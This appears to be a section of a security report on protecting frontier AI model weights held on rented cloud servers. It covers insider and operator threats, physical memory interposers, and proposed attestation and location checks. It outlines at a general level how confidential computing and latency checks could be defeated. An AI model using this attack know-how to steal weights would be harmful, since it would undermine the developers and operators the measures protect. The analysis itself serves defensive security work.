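Intel and the Confidential Computing Consortium rely on data-centre security to stop attacks that the hardware does not prevent. This is a good defence against an outsider using a slow method. In the middle estimate for an invasive attack, two probing stations would have to run beside the servers for about 25 weeks, and even a fairly careless operator would notice them. Data-centre security is less reliable against an interposer like DDRop's, which someone can install in minutes. Several groups of people may have that much time with an open server.

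| Who | Opportunity | Useful controls | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | Repeated access, sometimes with control of the host's software | Supervision, searches, separate teams for hardware and software | Staff who work together, or a dishonest operator |
| Repair technicians | Permission to open machines and fit new parts | An escort, inspection after each visit, spare parts from the operator's own stock | A tampered part that looks normal |
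| Shippers and suppliers | Time alone with the hardware before installation | Sealed packaging, X-rays compared with a known good machine | Changes inside a chip package |
| Host government | Power over customs, the operator and its staff | Keeping the weights out of that country | Little protection once the machine is there |

Having separate teams open servers and administer them is useful because TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the host's operating system as well as access to the memory modules. One corrupt technician could not carry out either attack alone, but could work with a hacker outside the building. The second Fireworks breach shows that an outsider can reach a company's machines by first breaking into the provider that hosts them.

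Every repair needs an inspection because an attacker can spread an attack over several visits, like the service engineer in Anderson and Kuhn's bank example. New equipment also needs a physical inspection because attestation can reveal a swapped GPU but not an added recording device.

An AI developer that rents its servers does not control most of these measures. The operator pays for the guards and searches, but the developer bears most of the loss if they fail, so the operator may spend too little on them. The developer can write requirements into the contract, but then has to check that the operator follows them.

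In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with 17 people and on security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They argue that market incentives alone may be too weak to make developers protect their systems against states. They suggest, among other things, giving AI developers more access to government programmes that vet staff and test security by simulating attacks. Of the three compliance schemes they outline, only the one the government would enforce by law includes in-person inspections. The others rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by third parties.

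### When the operator is the suspect

All these controls are much weaker if the operator is the thief. The operator hires the guards, keeps the access records and decides who escorts whom. It can also schedule fake maintenance for as long as an attack takes.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published its *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* in 2026. The framework's threat model includes a malicious insider at the cloud provider with full control of the host's software, and lists model theft as a possible motive. But it excludes probing and glitching (fault injection) because the provider's physical security is supposed to deal with them.

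This division is reasonable if the insider works remotely and the rest of the company is honest. It makes little sense if the insider has a key to the server room, and no sense if the provider's management ordered the theft. The document is a draft for public review, and MITRE notes that nobody has formally tested its list of threats.

ANSSI lists a malicious cloud provider as an example of a physical attacker and advises customers not to rely on confidential computing if the provider may be hostile. It recommends that they switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled environment.

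That advice is sound, but it can be expensive for a frontier developer, which may need more accelerators than it can house itself. A developer that builds its own data centre removes the outside operator, but its own employees then have access to the machines, and employees can also steal, as Ding did.

A dishonest operator may not need a physical attack. ANSSI points out that customers often let the cloud provider manage their encryption keys, and a provider that holds the key to the weights can decrypt them. The developer can avoid this by running its own key server or using another company's, but then an outage at either the key server or the cloud provider would stop the service.

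Cloud providers also supply some of the software inside a customer's confidential virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it. In October 2025 ANSSI judged that customers could not fully check this software in any current cloud offering, and that a rogue administrator might therefore be able to insert malicious code. A software attack could remain the cheapest option for some operators even when confidential computing is switched on.

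### Proving who runs a machine and where it is

A developer that trusts only some operators has to know whose machine it is sending the weights to. Attestation does not provide this information, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. A genuine attestation report could come from a guarded data centre or a thief's workshop.

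They propose to use an identifier that is unique to each Intel CPU, called the Protected Platform Identifier. The check would work as follows:

1. The cloud provider keeps a list of the identifiers of its machines.
2. The attestation report includes the CPU's identifier, or a value derived from it.
3. The customer checks that the identifier belongs to a machine on the provider's list.

Intel encrypts the identifier with a key pair, and only Intel holds the private key, so Rezabek and colleagues argue that nobody could change the identifier without Intel's involvement. Customers could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show that a machine belongs to a particular cloud provider without naming the provider. The scheme is harder to use when a virtual machine moves to another server, because the customer must check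 the new CPU. AMD and Arm processors work differently, so the industry would need a common standard.

This resembles the list of known CPUs that TEE.fail recommends, except that the provider compiles it. Neither list stops an attack on a listed machine. A stolen or resold CPU keeps its identifier, so the provider has to remove it from the list promptly.

The proposal does not reduce the need to trust the provider, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. They mention two alternatives that go further. Chip makers could design TEEs that withstand physical attacks, but the researchers consider this less likely because it would take new designs. Alternatively, an outside party could certify the site and the hardware, with sensors to detect anyone who opens a machine; they cite Apple's service as an example. Such sensors would help against a dishonest operator only if the operator could not switch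 them off or alter their readings.

Other proposals, mostly meant for enforcing export controls, would use response times to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. The method can show that a GPU is still in the right region, which helps a developer that wants to keep its weights away from a particular government. It cannot identify the building or show whether anyone has opened the server. A thief who had extracted the chip's key could use a computer near the trusted server to answer in the chip's place. The method also doesn't help against a dishonest operator, because the operator's servers are where the developer expects them to be.
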